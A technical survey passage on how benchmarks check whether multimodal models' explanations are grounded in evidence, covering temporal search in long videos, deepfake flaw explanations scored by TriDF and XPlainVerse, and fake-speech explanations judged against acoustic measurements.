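To test the watching stage, Gong and colleagues gave each system the correct moment but either dropped some of its frames or replaced them with frames from at least a minute away in the same video, keeping the original time labels. Accuracy changed by at most about 5 points, even with half the frames dropped or replaced. This result is the basis for their claim that search matters roughly four times as much as watching.

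That ratio depends on how much damage they chose to do. Replacing every frame would have had the system looking at the wrong moment, which is what the search experiment tested. They also only made watching worse and never gave the system a perfect description of the clue, so the experiments don't measure how much improving watching would help.

Their second claim is that wrong evidence does more harm than missing evidence. Dropping three quarters of the frames caused a fall in accuracy too small to distinguish from chance. Replacing the same share caused a larger fall, of 6.7 points instead of 5.7 for EVA and 4.3 instead of 1.7 for Video-R1. The direction is plausible, but EVA's one-point difference means little when the margins of error are about six points. With half the frames affected, replacement was clearly worse only for Video-R1, which scored 41.2% with frames replaced and 47.2% with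 frames dropped. The other two systems scored about the same either way.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they placed irrelevant or misleading subtitles over a video, or degraded the picture with noise, blur or compression. On the faithfulness questions, Qwen3-VL-32B kept 72% of its correct answers with the added subtitles and 82% on average with the degraded picture. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception and kept about 90% in both cases.

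### What the overlap measure rewards

Most benchmarks score a system's search by how closely its stretch of video matches the annotated one. The usual measure is temporal intersection over union:

overlap = time in both stretches / time in either stretch

The overlap is 1 if the two stretches are identical and 0 if they share no time. In the kitchen video, the clue runs from 4:00 to 4:10. If a system selects the 80 seconds from 3:25 to 4:45, the two stretches share 10 seconds and together cover 80, so the overlap is 10/80, or 0.125. The search scores poorly by this measure, even though the selection contains the entire clue.

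Gong and colleagues tested whether such a loose selection hurts the answer by widening the window around the clue for 300 questions. The accuracies are in per cent, and the window lengths assume a 10-second clue:

| Window | Overlap | EVA | VideoMind | Video-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.5 | 45.7 | 50.3 | 46.7 |
| 40 seconds | 0.25 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 44.3 |
| 80 seconds | 0.125 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 45.0 |
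| 160 seconds | 0.0625 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 39.3 |

Between 20 and 80 seconds, overlap falls by three quarters but accuracy falls by only 2 to 4 points. Each figure has a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so a modest loss in accuracy is still possible. Accuracy drops more clearly at 160 seconds, at least for EVA and Video-R1.

A likely reason is that fewer frames show the clue when a system spreads the same number of frames over more video. If it samples 32 evenly spaced frames from 80 seconds of video, about four fall within a 10-second clue. If it samples them from 160 seconds, about two do. If it samples them from the full 26 minutes, the frames are 49 seconds apart, and the chance that one falls within the clue is only about one in five.

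Overlap can also rank two selections in the wrong order. A 10-second window from 4:05 to 4:15 shares 5 seconds with the clue and scores 5/15, or 0.33, which is higher than the 80-second window's score even though the shorter window misses half the clue. If the display is readable only in the first few seconds of the clue, the higher-scoring window doesn't contain the evidence for the answer.

Benchmarks that reward tight overlap may therefore favour systems that are no better at answering. On *CG-Bench*, VideoMind had a higher mean overlap than EVA (7.1% against 4.5%), but EVA answered slightly more questions correctly. *TimeLens2* (2026) follows common practice by reporting the mean overlap and the share of selections that reach an overlap of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The 80-second window would fail at all three thresholds, as would a window at 21:00.

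People also score low on this measure. Those who watched the *CG-Bench* videos in full had a mean overlap of only 35.5% with the annotated clues. When Chen and colleagues counted a correct answer only if the overlap also passed a threshold, averaging over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, the human score fell from 90.3% to 29.8% and GPT-4o's score fell from 45.2% to 4.4%. The human result suggests that disagreement about where a clue starts and ends can cause much of such a drop.

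Gong and colleagues recommend asking instead whether the selection contains the clue, within a practical limit on its length. Without that limit, a system could select the whole video every time. Short selections also make explanations easier to check, a benefit that answer accuracy does not measure. A person checking an explanation has to watch whatever it cites, and it is much more reasonable to ask them to watch 10 seconds than 80.

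### Correct answers without support

The experiments so far count how often a system picks the correct option, so they do not show whether its account of the video is true. Gong and colleagues examined this in 900 outputs on questions from *Dr.V-Bench*, which has shorter videos. They found that, depending on the system, 42% to 65% of the correct answers lacked sufficient support in the video.

The verdicts come from an automatic checker, Dr.V. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dr.V*, describe how it works:

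1. GPT-4o lists the objects, events and causal claims in the question and answer.
2. Two detection programs look for each object, and the checker keeps the area where they agree.
3. For claims about time, two other models locate the events and the checker compares their order.
4. For causal claims, two vision-language models describe what happens during those events.
5. DeepSeek-R1 compares everything collected with the answer and looks for inconsistencies.

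Luo and colleagues tested the checker by sending its findings back to the model that had answered. GPT-4o's accuracy on their benchmark rose from 77.3% to 88.4%, which suggests that the findings are often useful. This gain does not show how often the checker calls a supported claim unsupported.

The checker may often raise false alarms. Gong and colleagues also ran it on 4,884 outputs from *CG-Bench*, and it flagged nearly all of them. Giving a system the correct moment raised accuracy by about 17 points but barely changed the checker's score. They attribute this to long answers with many claims and to the checker seeing only a sparse sample of frames. An event that lasts a second can easily fall between two frames, so the checker may treat it as invented. As with documents, each extra claim adds another chance of a false alarm.

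Gong and colleagues trust the *Dr.V-Bench* result because the checker separates the three systems by more than 20 points. But a checker that raises many false alarms could still rank systems correctly, so the 42% to 65% range may be too high. The range also covers only three open-weight systems and may not apply to the leading commercial models of late 2026.

Studies with human-marked evidence also find that models can answer correctly without locating the supporting evidence well. In *Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (2026), two models answered 67.6% and 69.0% of the questions correctly but differed by 17 points in how well they located the evidence in time. Larger models in the same family answered more questions correctly but were only marginally better at locating evidence. In *VideoZeroBench* (2026), the best model answered 24.8% of the questions correctly, but only 1.8% when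 it also had to locate the evidence accurately in both time and position in the frame. Part of that drop may reflect a strict standard, as with the human scores on *CG-Bench*.

Even when an explanation marks the right time, the marked content may not support the answer. *ASSEMBLE* (2026) acknowledges that measuring overlap does not test whether the cited content supports the answer. Removing the evidence is a more direct test. *When Does Temporal Grounding Help Video Reasoning?* (2026) builds a test set from questions that two judge models answer correctly when given the full video and when given only the marked evidence, but not when that evidence is removed. The marked evidence is therefore sufficient and necessary for those judges, but another model might reach the answer another way.

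*Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding* (Pu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds two checks into training. The model must write a list of observations, each with a start time, an end time and a description, before reasoning about them. The first check compares each description with the matching clip. In the second, another model receives the question and the list, but no video, and training rewards the first model if both reach the same answer. An observation about the display at 21:00 would pass the first check, so the second is needed to test whether the observations answer the question. But if the list given to the other model omits the times, or that model ignores them, "the display reads 3 °C" could pass both checks.

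The reward for accurate observations also discourages a model from saying too little, which the reward for grounded meme explanations did not. With *n* observations, the model earns the sum of their support scores divided by the larger of *n* and 0.6 + 0.8*n*. One perfect observation earns 0.71, two earn 0.91, and three or more earn the full 1. The checker's training data also has weaknesses. When annotators reviewed 200 descriptions that were supposed to contain an error, they agreed in only 78% of cases.

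### Citing the sound or the picture, and the second

A stricter approach is to require a citation for every observable fact. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, ask models to state whether each such fact comes from the sound or the picture, and at what time. Their evaluation sets aside sentences of pure reasoning, which need no citation, and checks each fact in the remaining sentences against the segments cited for it.

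One sentence in their paper reports a convention from a lecture, that "repulsive forces are positive", and cites the sound from 0:42 to 0:46 and the picture at 0:45. It contains two facts, that a convention is being defined and that repulsive forces are positive. The two citations together support both facts, so recall is 1. The picture is unnecessary for the first fact, so only three of the four pairings of a fact with a citation count as relevant, and precision is 0.75. Attribution is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.86. The overall score also depends on coverage, the share of observable sentences with at least one citation:

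score = coverage × attribution

This standard can be very strict about time. Two models quoted a singer introducing a song called "Song To You", and a person following either model's citation would hear the words. The model that cited 0:06–0:07 passed, but the one that cited only 0:06 failed because the phrase lasts about a second and a half.

Wan and colleagues tested eight models on questions from *WorldSense*, which mostly involves recognizing sights and sounds, and *Video-MMMU*, which requires reasoning about figures and graphs. Among models that process both sound and pictures, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on both, with 69.2 out of 100 on *WorldSense* and 56.9 on *Video-MMMU*.

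On *Video-MMMU*, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both answered 86.0% of the questions correctly when they had to give citations, but Pro's citation score was only 41.8. Pro's main fault was leaving citations out. It cited evidence for only 63.4% of the sentences that needed it, compared with 88.2% for Flash, although its attribution was slightly higher, at 67.3 against 64.5. Wan and colleagues take Pro's low score as a sign that stronger models answer from general knowledge and invent citations, but these figures, which are their own, point to missing citations instead.

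Adding citations after the answer was finished raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on *WorldSense* from 51.7 to 65.2 but lowered its attribution score on *Video-MMMU* from 67.3 to 43.7. On *Video-MMMU*, Wan and colleagues saw models attach reasoning steps to introductory frames or unrelated diagrams. Making Gemini 3 Flash write a small program that gathers evidence before answering raised its *WorldSense* score by an average of 9.6 points, but accuracy fell by 7.4 points.

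The clearest fabrications came from models that cannot process sound but cited the soundtrack anyway. In one case, 31.6% of a model's citations were to audio it had never received. The evaluation marked some of these citations as correct. A model can use a picture of a speaker or a caption on the screen to infer what the soundtrack probably contains. The resulting citation leads a user to real evidence but misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

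The automatic scores agree well with human scores overall, with a correlation of 0.86 across 80 responses. Most of that agreement may come from coverage, where the correlation is 0.97, because it is easy to see whether a sentence has a citation. The correlations are lower for whether the citations support the facts, at 0.59 for recall and 0.65 for precision. No model got more than 21.8 on the ten *Video-MMMU* questions that people scored. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, later got 41.5 in the automatic evaluation, which used different questions. Ten questions are too few to tell whether the automatic judge is too lenient or those questions were unusually hard.

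## Explanations of deepfake images and videos: naming flaws that are not there

A deepfake is an image, video or recording in which AI has altered or invented a person's identity, appearance or actions. Vision-language models can judge whether a sample is a deepfake and explain why, which could help a journalist or a court that needs reasons as well as a verdict. The explanation has to point to the often small flaws that reveal the manipulation, such as a blurred seam along the jaw. An accurate description of the picture is not enough, because a fake portrait and a real one both show a face, a shirt and a wall.

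Some descriptions of flaws fit almost any picture. *TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which InternVL2.5-8B, a small open-weight model, judged that a sample showing a person in a sweatshirt was probably manipulated. The model listed ten flaws, including a slightly blurred background, slightly bent fingers, and a sweatshirt that was darker in some areas. Most pictures of people in sweatshirts would fit that description. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a more useful answer about a picture of a cat in a pet shop. It pointed out that the cat stood on a bright white surface under strong ceiling lights but cast almost no shadow, which a reader can check.

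Real photographs can also have blur and odd shadows. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) describes a detector that labeled real photographs of a cyclist and a chef as fake because it mistook motion blur and low-light grain for artificial skin texture. Good fakes may have few visible flaws. In *XPlainVerse* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), people shown 21 fakes that had passed a quality filter judged them real 45% of the time and manipulated 46% of the time. A model that correctly flags such a fake may have little visible evidence to cite.

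### A list of flaws to check against

TriDF is a benchmark of about 5,000 pairs, each with a real image, video or speech recording and a fake counterpart. It covers 16 kinds of deepfake, from face swaps to fully generated scenes. At least three annotators compared each fake with its real counterpart and chose the flaws they saw from a fixed list, and a flaw counted if a majority chose it. Jiang-Lin and colleagues did not let AI suggest any labels, because GPT-4o had reached only 59% accuracy at detecting deepfakes in an earlier benchmark.

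The list has 20 kinds of visual flaw. Half are "quality" flaws, such as blur, flicker and visible boundaries where parts should blend. The annotators also marked where these appeared. The other half are "semantic" flaws that take some knowledge of the world to notice, such as distorted limbs, unreadable text or shadows that don't match the light.

Models are poor at detecting these flaws even when a question names one. On true-or-false questions about whether a particular flaw was present, or where it was, the best model, GPT-5, got 60.2% correct, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

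To test explanations, TriDF uses two types of open question. Type A tells the model that the sample is a deepfake and asks it to describe every noticeable flaw. Type B mixes real and fake samples without revealing which is which, and the model must give a verdict before it lists any flaws. Another language model then reads the answer and records which flaws on the list it mentions. If *N* is the set of flaws the model named and *A* is the set that the annotators marked, the scores are

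Cover = (flaws in both *N* and *A*) / (flaws in *A*)

CHAIR = 1 − (flaws in both *N* and *A*) / (flaws in *N*)

Hal = 1 if CHAIR is above 0, and 0 otherwise

F-score = 1.25 × (1 − CHAIR) × Cover / (0.25 × (1 − CHAIR) + Cover)

Suppose the annotators marked blur, a blending boundary, unnatural skin texture and an unnatural gaze. The model's explanation lists blur, unnatural skin texture, inconsistent lighting, a wrong shadow and odd colours. It includes two of the four annotated flaws, so Cover is 0.5. Three of the five flaws it lists were not annotated, so CHAIR is 0.6 and Hal is 1. The F-score is 1.25 × 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.42.

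The F-score gives precision (1 − CHAIR) twice the importance of Cover, on the grounds that naming a flaw that is not there does more harm than leaving out a real one. This favours cautious answers. If the model had named only the blur, its Cover would have been 0.25, but its F-score would have risen to 0.63.

### Longer answers, more real flaws and more invented ones

These are the Type A results for four models, which knew that every sample was fake:

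| Model | Images: Cover | Images: CHAIR | Images: F-score | Videos: Cover | Videos: CHAIR | Videos: F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

On average, more than half the flaws each model named were not among the annotated ones. Between 87% and nearly 100% of the answers contained at least one such flaw.

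Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most annotated flaws, but its answers were about twice as long as other models' and named more unsupported flaws. For an image with four annotated flaws, its averages correspond very roughly to naming seven flaws, four of them unsupported, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to naming five, two or three of them unsupported. Length is not the only cause of unsupported flaws, because GPT-5 had a higher CHAIR than Claude on both images and videos while finding fewer annotated flaws.

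Without the hint that the sample was fake, the models found much less. On images, Claude's Cover fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and GPT-5's from 0.44 to 0.27. Gemini gave the most correct verdicts on images, at 73.1%, but only 59.8% of its verdicts on videos were correct. No commercial model had a Cover above 0.21 on videos.

The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and there are few results for newer ones. *Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) ran the Type B image questions on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model from 2026. It gave the right verdict 69.7% of the time, more often than GPT-5, but its Cover was only 0.07. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on generated images with visible flaws. The strongest model detected 99.4% of the flawed images but answered all four questions about the flaw correctly for only 53.3% of them. Models that readily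 reported flaws also reported them in images without any. None of these results covers the leading commercial models of late 2026, which may well see more.

### What the scores count as invented

A CHAIR of 0.6 means that 60% of the flaws the model named were missing from the annotators' list. Some of those flaws may be real, because the list may be incomplete. A majority vote also removes a real flaw if only one of three annotators noticed it. In a study by Narang and colleagues, five people independently explained the same ten fakes. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was only 0.50 on which parts looked manipulated and 0.44 on the visual evidence.

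In *DF-CBM*, Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026) allowed for this when they trained a detector on written descriptions of flaws. If nobody had mentioned a particular flaw in a fake image, they gave the label "absent" only 15% of its normal weight, because the flaw might still be there. By contrast, if a model names a flaw that is not on the list, TriDF counts it as invented.

The fixed list can also hide invented flaws. TriDF discards any claim that fits none of its categories, so an unusual invented detail doesn't lower the model's score. The scores also seem to compare only the kind of flaw and not its location. If so, a model that reports blur around the ear gets credit when the annotators marked blur around the mouth, and a stock phrase about blur will often match by chance. A program that listed the most common flaws for every sample, regardless of its content, would be a useful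 comparison.

In Type B questions, CHAIR also mixes fabrication with failure to detect fakes. If a model calls a fake authentic, TriDF sets CHAIR to 1 for that answer, even if the model named no flaws. Suppose two models each invent half the flaws they name whenever they recognise a fake. One recognises 80% of the fakes, so its average CHAIR is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. The other recognises 40%, so its average is 0.8. The second model looks more prone to fabrication, although the two differ only in how many fakes they recognise.

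The effect on real results can be large. InternVL3.5-8B had a CHAIR of 0.58 on fake images when it was told they were fake and 0.97 when it wasn't. Its Cover also fell from 0.43 to 0.03, so the model probably labeled most of the fakes authentic rather than becoming much worse at describing them.

Chen and colleagues explain that the flaw scores apply only to fakes, so flaws that a model invents in a real photograph do not affect CHAIR. These inventions count only as wrong verdicts, though they may be the most harmful kind because they could lead someone to dismiss genuine evidence.

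Jiang-Lin and colleagues argue that invented flaws disrupt a model's verdicts, but their evidence is weak. Across 22 models, those with a higher CHAIR on Type A tended to have lower accuracy on Type B (a correlation of about −0.60). But an answer with no recognisable flaws also gets a CHAIR of 1, so a model that is bad at the task would show the same pattern. They also report that when CHAIR is 1, detection stays near chance however high Cover is. By their own formulas, though, an answer with a CHAIR of 1 contains no annotated flaws and so has a Cover of 0, unless the 1 is a penalty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how inventions affect verdicts.

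### Starting from a known edit

XPlainVerse avoids a fixed list by starting from planned edits. A language model proposes a change to a real photograph, such as replacing the number 14 on a microphone with 99, and an image generator carries it out. Another model lists the visible differences between the two pictures. A judge model then discards the fake if the intended change is missing or if unintended changes dominate. This step removed 56.5% of about 609,000 candidates. The dataset has 530,000 fakes and 470,000 real images, including distorted copies added to test robustness.

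Each fake comes with a reference explanation written by a model that saw the original photograph, the edit instruction and the list of differences. For the microphone, the reference describes the digits as unnaturally sharp and flat against a slightly worn surface. To score another model's explanation, a small language model lists the objects or regions that each text describes as suspicious and the visual evidence that each text cites. It then checks what share of the explanation's items the reference supports (precision) and what share of the reference's items the explanation mentions (recall). The harmonic mean of the two is called the EntityScore for objects and the EvidenceScore for evidence. An explanation that correctly identifies the microphone but complains about its shadow could get a high EntityScore and a low EvidenceScore.

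Ordinary measures of text similarity largely miss such errors. On images from familiar generators, explanations from GPT-5-mini and an untrained Qwen3.5-4B were almost equally similar to the references (0.60 and 0.59), but their EvidenceScores were 0.17 and 0.07.

Gemini 3 Flash also had an EvidenceScore of 0.17 on these images, although it was much better than GPT-5-mini at detecting fakes. After training on the dataset, Qwen3.5-4B reached 0.37. On images from generators it had not seen in training, its detection score fell from 94% to 33%, far below Gemini's 72%. Its EvidenceScore on those images was still higher than Gemini's, at 0.22 against 0.14. This may be partly because training taught it to write like the references.

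The checker never sees the image, so its scores depend entirely on the references. The reference writer knows that the image is fake and what has changed, and must give reasons for calling it fake. Even if the digits on the microphone look natural, the writer has an incentive to describe them as too sharp. A model then gains points for repeating the invented flaw and loses points for noticing a real one that the reference omits.

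Narang and colleagues had ten people rate samples of the references. The average rating for unsupported claims was 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better. When raters compared the model's explanations with ones by human annotators, they thought the model's had fewer unsupported claims 47% of the time and the human ones 27% of the time, and the rest were ties. This was the model's narrowest lead on any criterion. The raters judged whole explanations instead of checking each claim, so convincing prose may have influenced them.

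### The ACM Multimedia challenge

*Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 public competition that used a subset of XPlainVerse. Teams submitted a verdict and two explanations, one technical and one simple, for each of 200,000 hidden test images. Detection made up half of the final score. EntityScore and EvidenceScore contributed 15% each, and the remaining 20% came from similarity to the references and the readability of the simple explanation.

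The five finalists scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for detection but only between 0.34 and 0.42 for evidence. The winner, Pixel Sleuth, scored 0.94 for detection, 0.53 for entities and 0.42 for evidence. Its entity and evidence scores are close to the 0.50 and 0.44 that human annotators got when compared with one another, so a perfect score of 1 is not a realistic target. The comparison is rough, because the human scores come from only ten images and the challenge used references written by models.

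Pixel Sleuth used one group of networks to detect fakes and a separate language model to explain them. The explanation may therefore name a real flaw that did not influence the verdict.

### Inspecting one region at a time

One way to discourage stock phrases is to make the model examine particular parts of the image before it gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues do this without any extra training:

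1. The model writes an answer about the image. The researchers then run the same answer with a blurred copy and compare how much attention the model pays to each part of the two pictures. Parts that lose attention when blurred probably matter for their fine detail.
2. A program groups the most affected parts into at most three regions.
3. The model inspects each region separately, with its attention steered there, and reports any irregularity and how strong the evidence is.
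4. After a filter removes weak and duplicate reports, the model looks at the whole image again, treats the remaining reports as tentative and gives a verdict.

These are the results for TriDF's Type B image questions, before and after the change:

| Model | Correct verdicts (%) | Cover | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.8 → 54.6 | 0.03 → 0.22 | 0.97 → 0.64 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 42.1 → 53.2 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.80 |
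| MiMo-VL-7B | 56.5 → 60.9 | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.1 → 64.1 | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.7 → 69.7 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.94 → 0.87 |

The two InternVL models improved most, but they had probably missed most of the fakes before, and each missed fake counts as a CHAIR of 1. Detecting more fakes would therefore lower their CHAIR even if their descriptions were no better grounded. InternVL3.5-8B's new CHAIR of 0.64 is still higher than the unmodified model's 0.58 when it was told the images were fake. MiMo-VL-7B's Cover fell by half, and its CHAIR hardly changed.

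Further tests on InternVL3.5-8B suggest that inspecting regions separately matters more than choosing them well. Always inspecting the eyes, nose and mouth lowered CHAIR to 0.67, about 90% of the full method's improvement. Asking the model to choose its own regions, without steering its attention, lowered CHAIR only to 0.89. Even with the full method, the model can still misjudge a flaw it has found. In a manipulated railway scene, it identified the blurred background that annotators had marked, but its explanation said the blur could be natural focus, and it classified the image as authentic.

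For generated videos, *Verus-Insight* (2026) uses a similar restriction when checking observations that part of a video looks normal. A verifier model examines only a named target, time range and region. It is not told whether the video is fake and may answer "uncertain", which should make it less likely to look for evidence that fits a given verdict.

Tsoumplekas and colleagues go further and remove free prose. Their detector, DF-CBM, estimates the probability of six kinds of flaw in a face and looks for each mainly in the regions where it could plausibly occur. A weighted sum of the six probabilities gives the verdict. Users can see how much each flaw contributed and where the detector looked, and changing a probability changes the verdict in a predictable way.

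On eight manipulation methods that were not in its training data, DF-CBM scored an average of 0.90 at telling fakes from real faces, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best detector without such a restriction scored 0.98. DF-CBM was less reliable at identifying the flaws themselves, with a balanced accuracy of 67.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Missing labels could account for some of the low accuracy. The six numbers may also carry other signs of fakery, because the training rewarded correct verdicts as well as correctly identified flaws. A high probability for a distorted mouth would then help produce the right verdict even if the mouth looked normal.

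## Explanations of fake speech: comparing words with acoustic measurements

A program can measure many properties of a sound recording exactly, so some claims about fake speech are easier to check than claims about a fake picture. Suppose that a bank receives a voice message from a customer who wants to move money. A model calls the message fake and explains:

> The speaker hardly pauses, the pitch is unusually flat, and the recording has almost no energy above 4,000 Hz, which points to a speech synthesiser.

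A program can measure how much of the recording is silent, how much the pitch varies and what share of the energy lies above 4,000 Hz. If that share is 20%, the third claim is false. The claim about pitch also needs a comparison with genuine speakers, because "unusually" depends on how much their pitch varies. The last part, that the missing energy points to a synthesiser, is an interpretation. No measurement of this recording can settle it, because ordinary telephone lines also remove high frequencies.

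Models can interpret the same cue in opposite ways. Chou, Zhu and Koppisetti (2026), in *ICLAD*, asked audio language models for evidence that a recording was real and for evidence that it was fake. A model could cite the same glitch in an interview for both. A checker that only confirmed that the glitch was present would accept both explanations.

A transcript may be enough to check claims about what someone said. *SEABED* (2026) gives an LLM judge a transcript and other reference data, and the judge labels a model's reasoning as grounded, partial, ungrounded or contradictory. This can catch a misheard number, but a transcript doesn't show whether the pitch was flat.

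### Four tasks and 35 features

Wan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SEAR*, tested whether models that explain their verdicts on fake speech can identify and measure the acoustic evidence. Their benchmark has four tasks:

1. Verdict: decide whether a recording is genuine or fake.
2. Strongest cue: choose the acoustic feature that most strongly indicates a fake.
3. Measured value: choose the correct value of a given feature.
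4. Written explanation: explain the verdict in free text, using evidence from the signal.

The recordings come from two public collections, ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 2021. Both test sets contain fakes made with the same 13 methods, but the 2021 versions have also passed through telephone or internet-call systems.

A program measures 35 features of each recording. Some are easy to describe:

- The silence ratio is the share of the recording that is silent.
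- The high-frequency energy ratio is the share of the sound's energy at high frequencies.
- The spectral centroid is the average frequency of the sound, with louder frequencies counting more. A hissing "s" raises it and a low hum lowers it.

Twenty of the 35 acoustic measurements are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which together summarise the broad shape of the sound's spectrum on a scale that approximates human hearing. A single coefficient has no everyday meaning, and nobody could tell by ear that, for example, the seventh was too low.

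Wan and colleagues counted a feature as evidence if its values differ clearly between fake and genuine recordings, either overall or for one method of faking. For each of these features, they chose the range of values that best distinguishes fake recordings from genuine ones. They flagged a feature in a recording when its value fell in that range. The correct answer to the second task is the flagged feature whose range best separates the two groups across the whole collection, or "no anomaly" if nothing is flagged. The flagged features and their values also form the reference explanation for the fourth task. Six people inspected 5,400 of the resulting questions for errors and ambiguity.

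This definition of the strongest cue is debatable. Suppose the rule for the spectral centroid separates fakes from genuine speech slightly better than the rule for silence. If a recording triggers both, the centroid counts as the correct answer, even if its value is barely suspicious and the recording has no pauses. The features also describe the recording as a whole, so a metallic click that lasts a tenth of a second may not trigger any rule. A model that correctly pointed out the click would then get no credit.

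### Similar wording, wrong evidence

Wan and colleagues tested six models on 2,000 recordings from each of four sets. These are the results for the 2019 test recordings, all on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Verdict (F1) | Strongest cue | Measured value | Explanation (BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 39.1 | 24.2 | 23.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.2 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 83.6 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 22.3 | 84.0 |
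| MOSS-Audio | 23.5 | 11.8 | 23.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 48.6 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 84.6 |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 12.5 | 83.3 |

Across all four sets, no model scored above 24.3% on the cue task or 25.79% on the value task, and guessing would give about 25% on each. Their explanations still had BERTScores, which measure similarity to a reference text, between 83% and 85%.

Many of the cue and value results are well below chance. With 2,000 questions, random guessing would rarely score more than two percentage points from 25%, so MOSS-Audio's 11.8% on the cue is not the result of guessing alone. The models may have preferred certain wrong options, perhaps because those options mentioned features that people often associate with synthetic speech.

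*VeriSpoof* (Xiao and Dang, 2026) reports that 63,882 of the 71,237 recordings in the 2019 test set, or about 90%, are fake. A program that called every recording fake would get an F1 of about 47. The verdicts of Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the best of the six models tested, scored only slightly higher, at 48.6. Two of the six are commercial, but neither is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why similarity scores miss fabrication

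BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on its context. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. This gives credit for synonyms, but it also gives a lot of credit for false details. Compare these two sentences:

> The spectral centroid is 2,445 Hz, which is higher than in genuine speech and suggests that the recording is fake.

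> The spectral centroid is 1,445 Hz, which is lower than in genuine speech and suggests that the recording is fake.

The sentences differ in only two words, and each is similar in meaning and use to the one it replaces. The score would therefore be high, although at most one of the sentences can be true of a given recording.

*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, acknowledged this weakness. The measure gave high similarity scores to a translation with "Tuesday" in place of "Monday" and to another with "English" in place of "German". *MedMeta* (2026) found the same problem in summaries of medical research. Deliberately false conclusions scored between 0.840 and 0.845, and sound ones scored between 0.835 and 0.855. For four of the six models, the false conclusions had a very slightly higher average.

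Wan and colleagues have more direct evidence from the speech task. They asked four models for explanations, giving each model either its own answers about the cue and its value or those answers plus the correct ones. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each explanation matched the reference evidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Adding the correct answers raised the average rating by 0.64 to 1.31 points, but BERTScore changed by at most 0.79 points out of 100. For Qwen2-Audio on the 2019 recordings, the rating rose from 2.54 to 3.52 and BERTScore fell slightly. GPT-4o-mini can miss errors too, but its ratings at least changed with the evidence the models were given.

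The scores of 83% to 85% therefore show little more than that the models write in the style of a forensic report. Wan and colleagues also don't report the score for an explanation written for a different recording. If that score were 82%, nearly all of the apparent success would come from shared vocabulary.

### Measuring the recording with a tool

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni a program that measures the 35 features and compares them with genuine speech. For each feature, the program stores the median value in genuine training recordings and the median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from that median. Half the genuine recordings lie within this distance. The deviation of a new recording is

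deviation = (measured value − median) / (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations if the values follow a bell curve. Suppose the spectral centroid of genuine recordings has a median of 2,000 Hz and a median absolute deviation of 100 Hz, and the new recording has a centroid of 2,445 Hz. The deviation is 445 / (1.4826 × 100), or about 3.0, so the new recording's centroid is far above the typical genuine value.

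A deviation of 3.0 in one feature is weak evidence of a fake when the program checks 35 features. If the features were independent and followed bell curves, about 9% of genuine recordings would have at least one deviation that large in either direction. The phone line, the microphone or an unusual voice could also cause a large deviation.

In the "fixed" version of the method, the program measures everything and passes the largest deviations to the model. In the "adaptive" version, the model chooses what to measure. For the cue and value tasks, the program picks the option whose value is closest to its own measurement, and the model cannot overrule it. For the written explanation, the program supplies a core of measured facts. The model may add an interpretation, but the program discards any that mentions an unmeasured feature or an unsupported value.

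The table compares these versions with the model alone and the program alone. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the threshold where it wrongly flags genuine speech as often as it misses fakes. Lower is better, and guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Equal error rate, 2019 / 2021 (%) | Strongest cue, 2019 / 2021 (%) | Explanation rating, 2019 / 2021 (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 36.3 / 36.4 | 18.7 / 23.9 | 1.17 / 1.20 |
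| Program alone | 17.7 / 41.6 | 95.9 / 84.1 | – |
| Fixed | 24.5 / 33.5 | 95.9 / 84.1 | 2.03 / 1.36 |
| Adaptive | 34.3 / 41.6 | 95.9 / 84.1 | 1.67 / 1.18 |

On the value task, every method with the program scored 99.99% or 100%. The language model contributes nothing to the scores on this task or the cue task, and both results are largely built in. On the value task, the program computes the same quantities that define the correct answers. On the cue task, the wrong options don't match the measurements, so the program can find the right one by comparing numbers, without judging which cue best indicates a fake.

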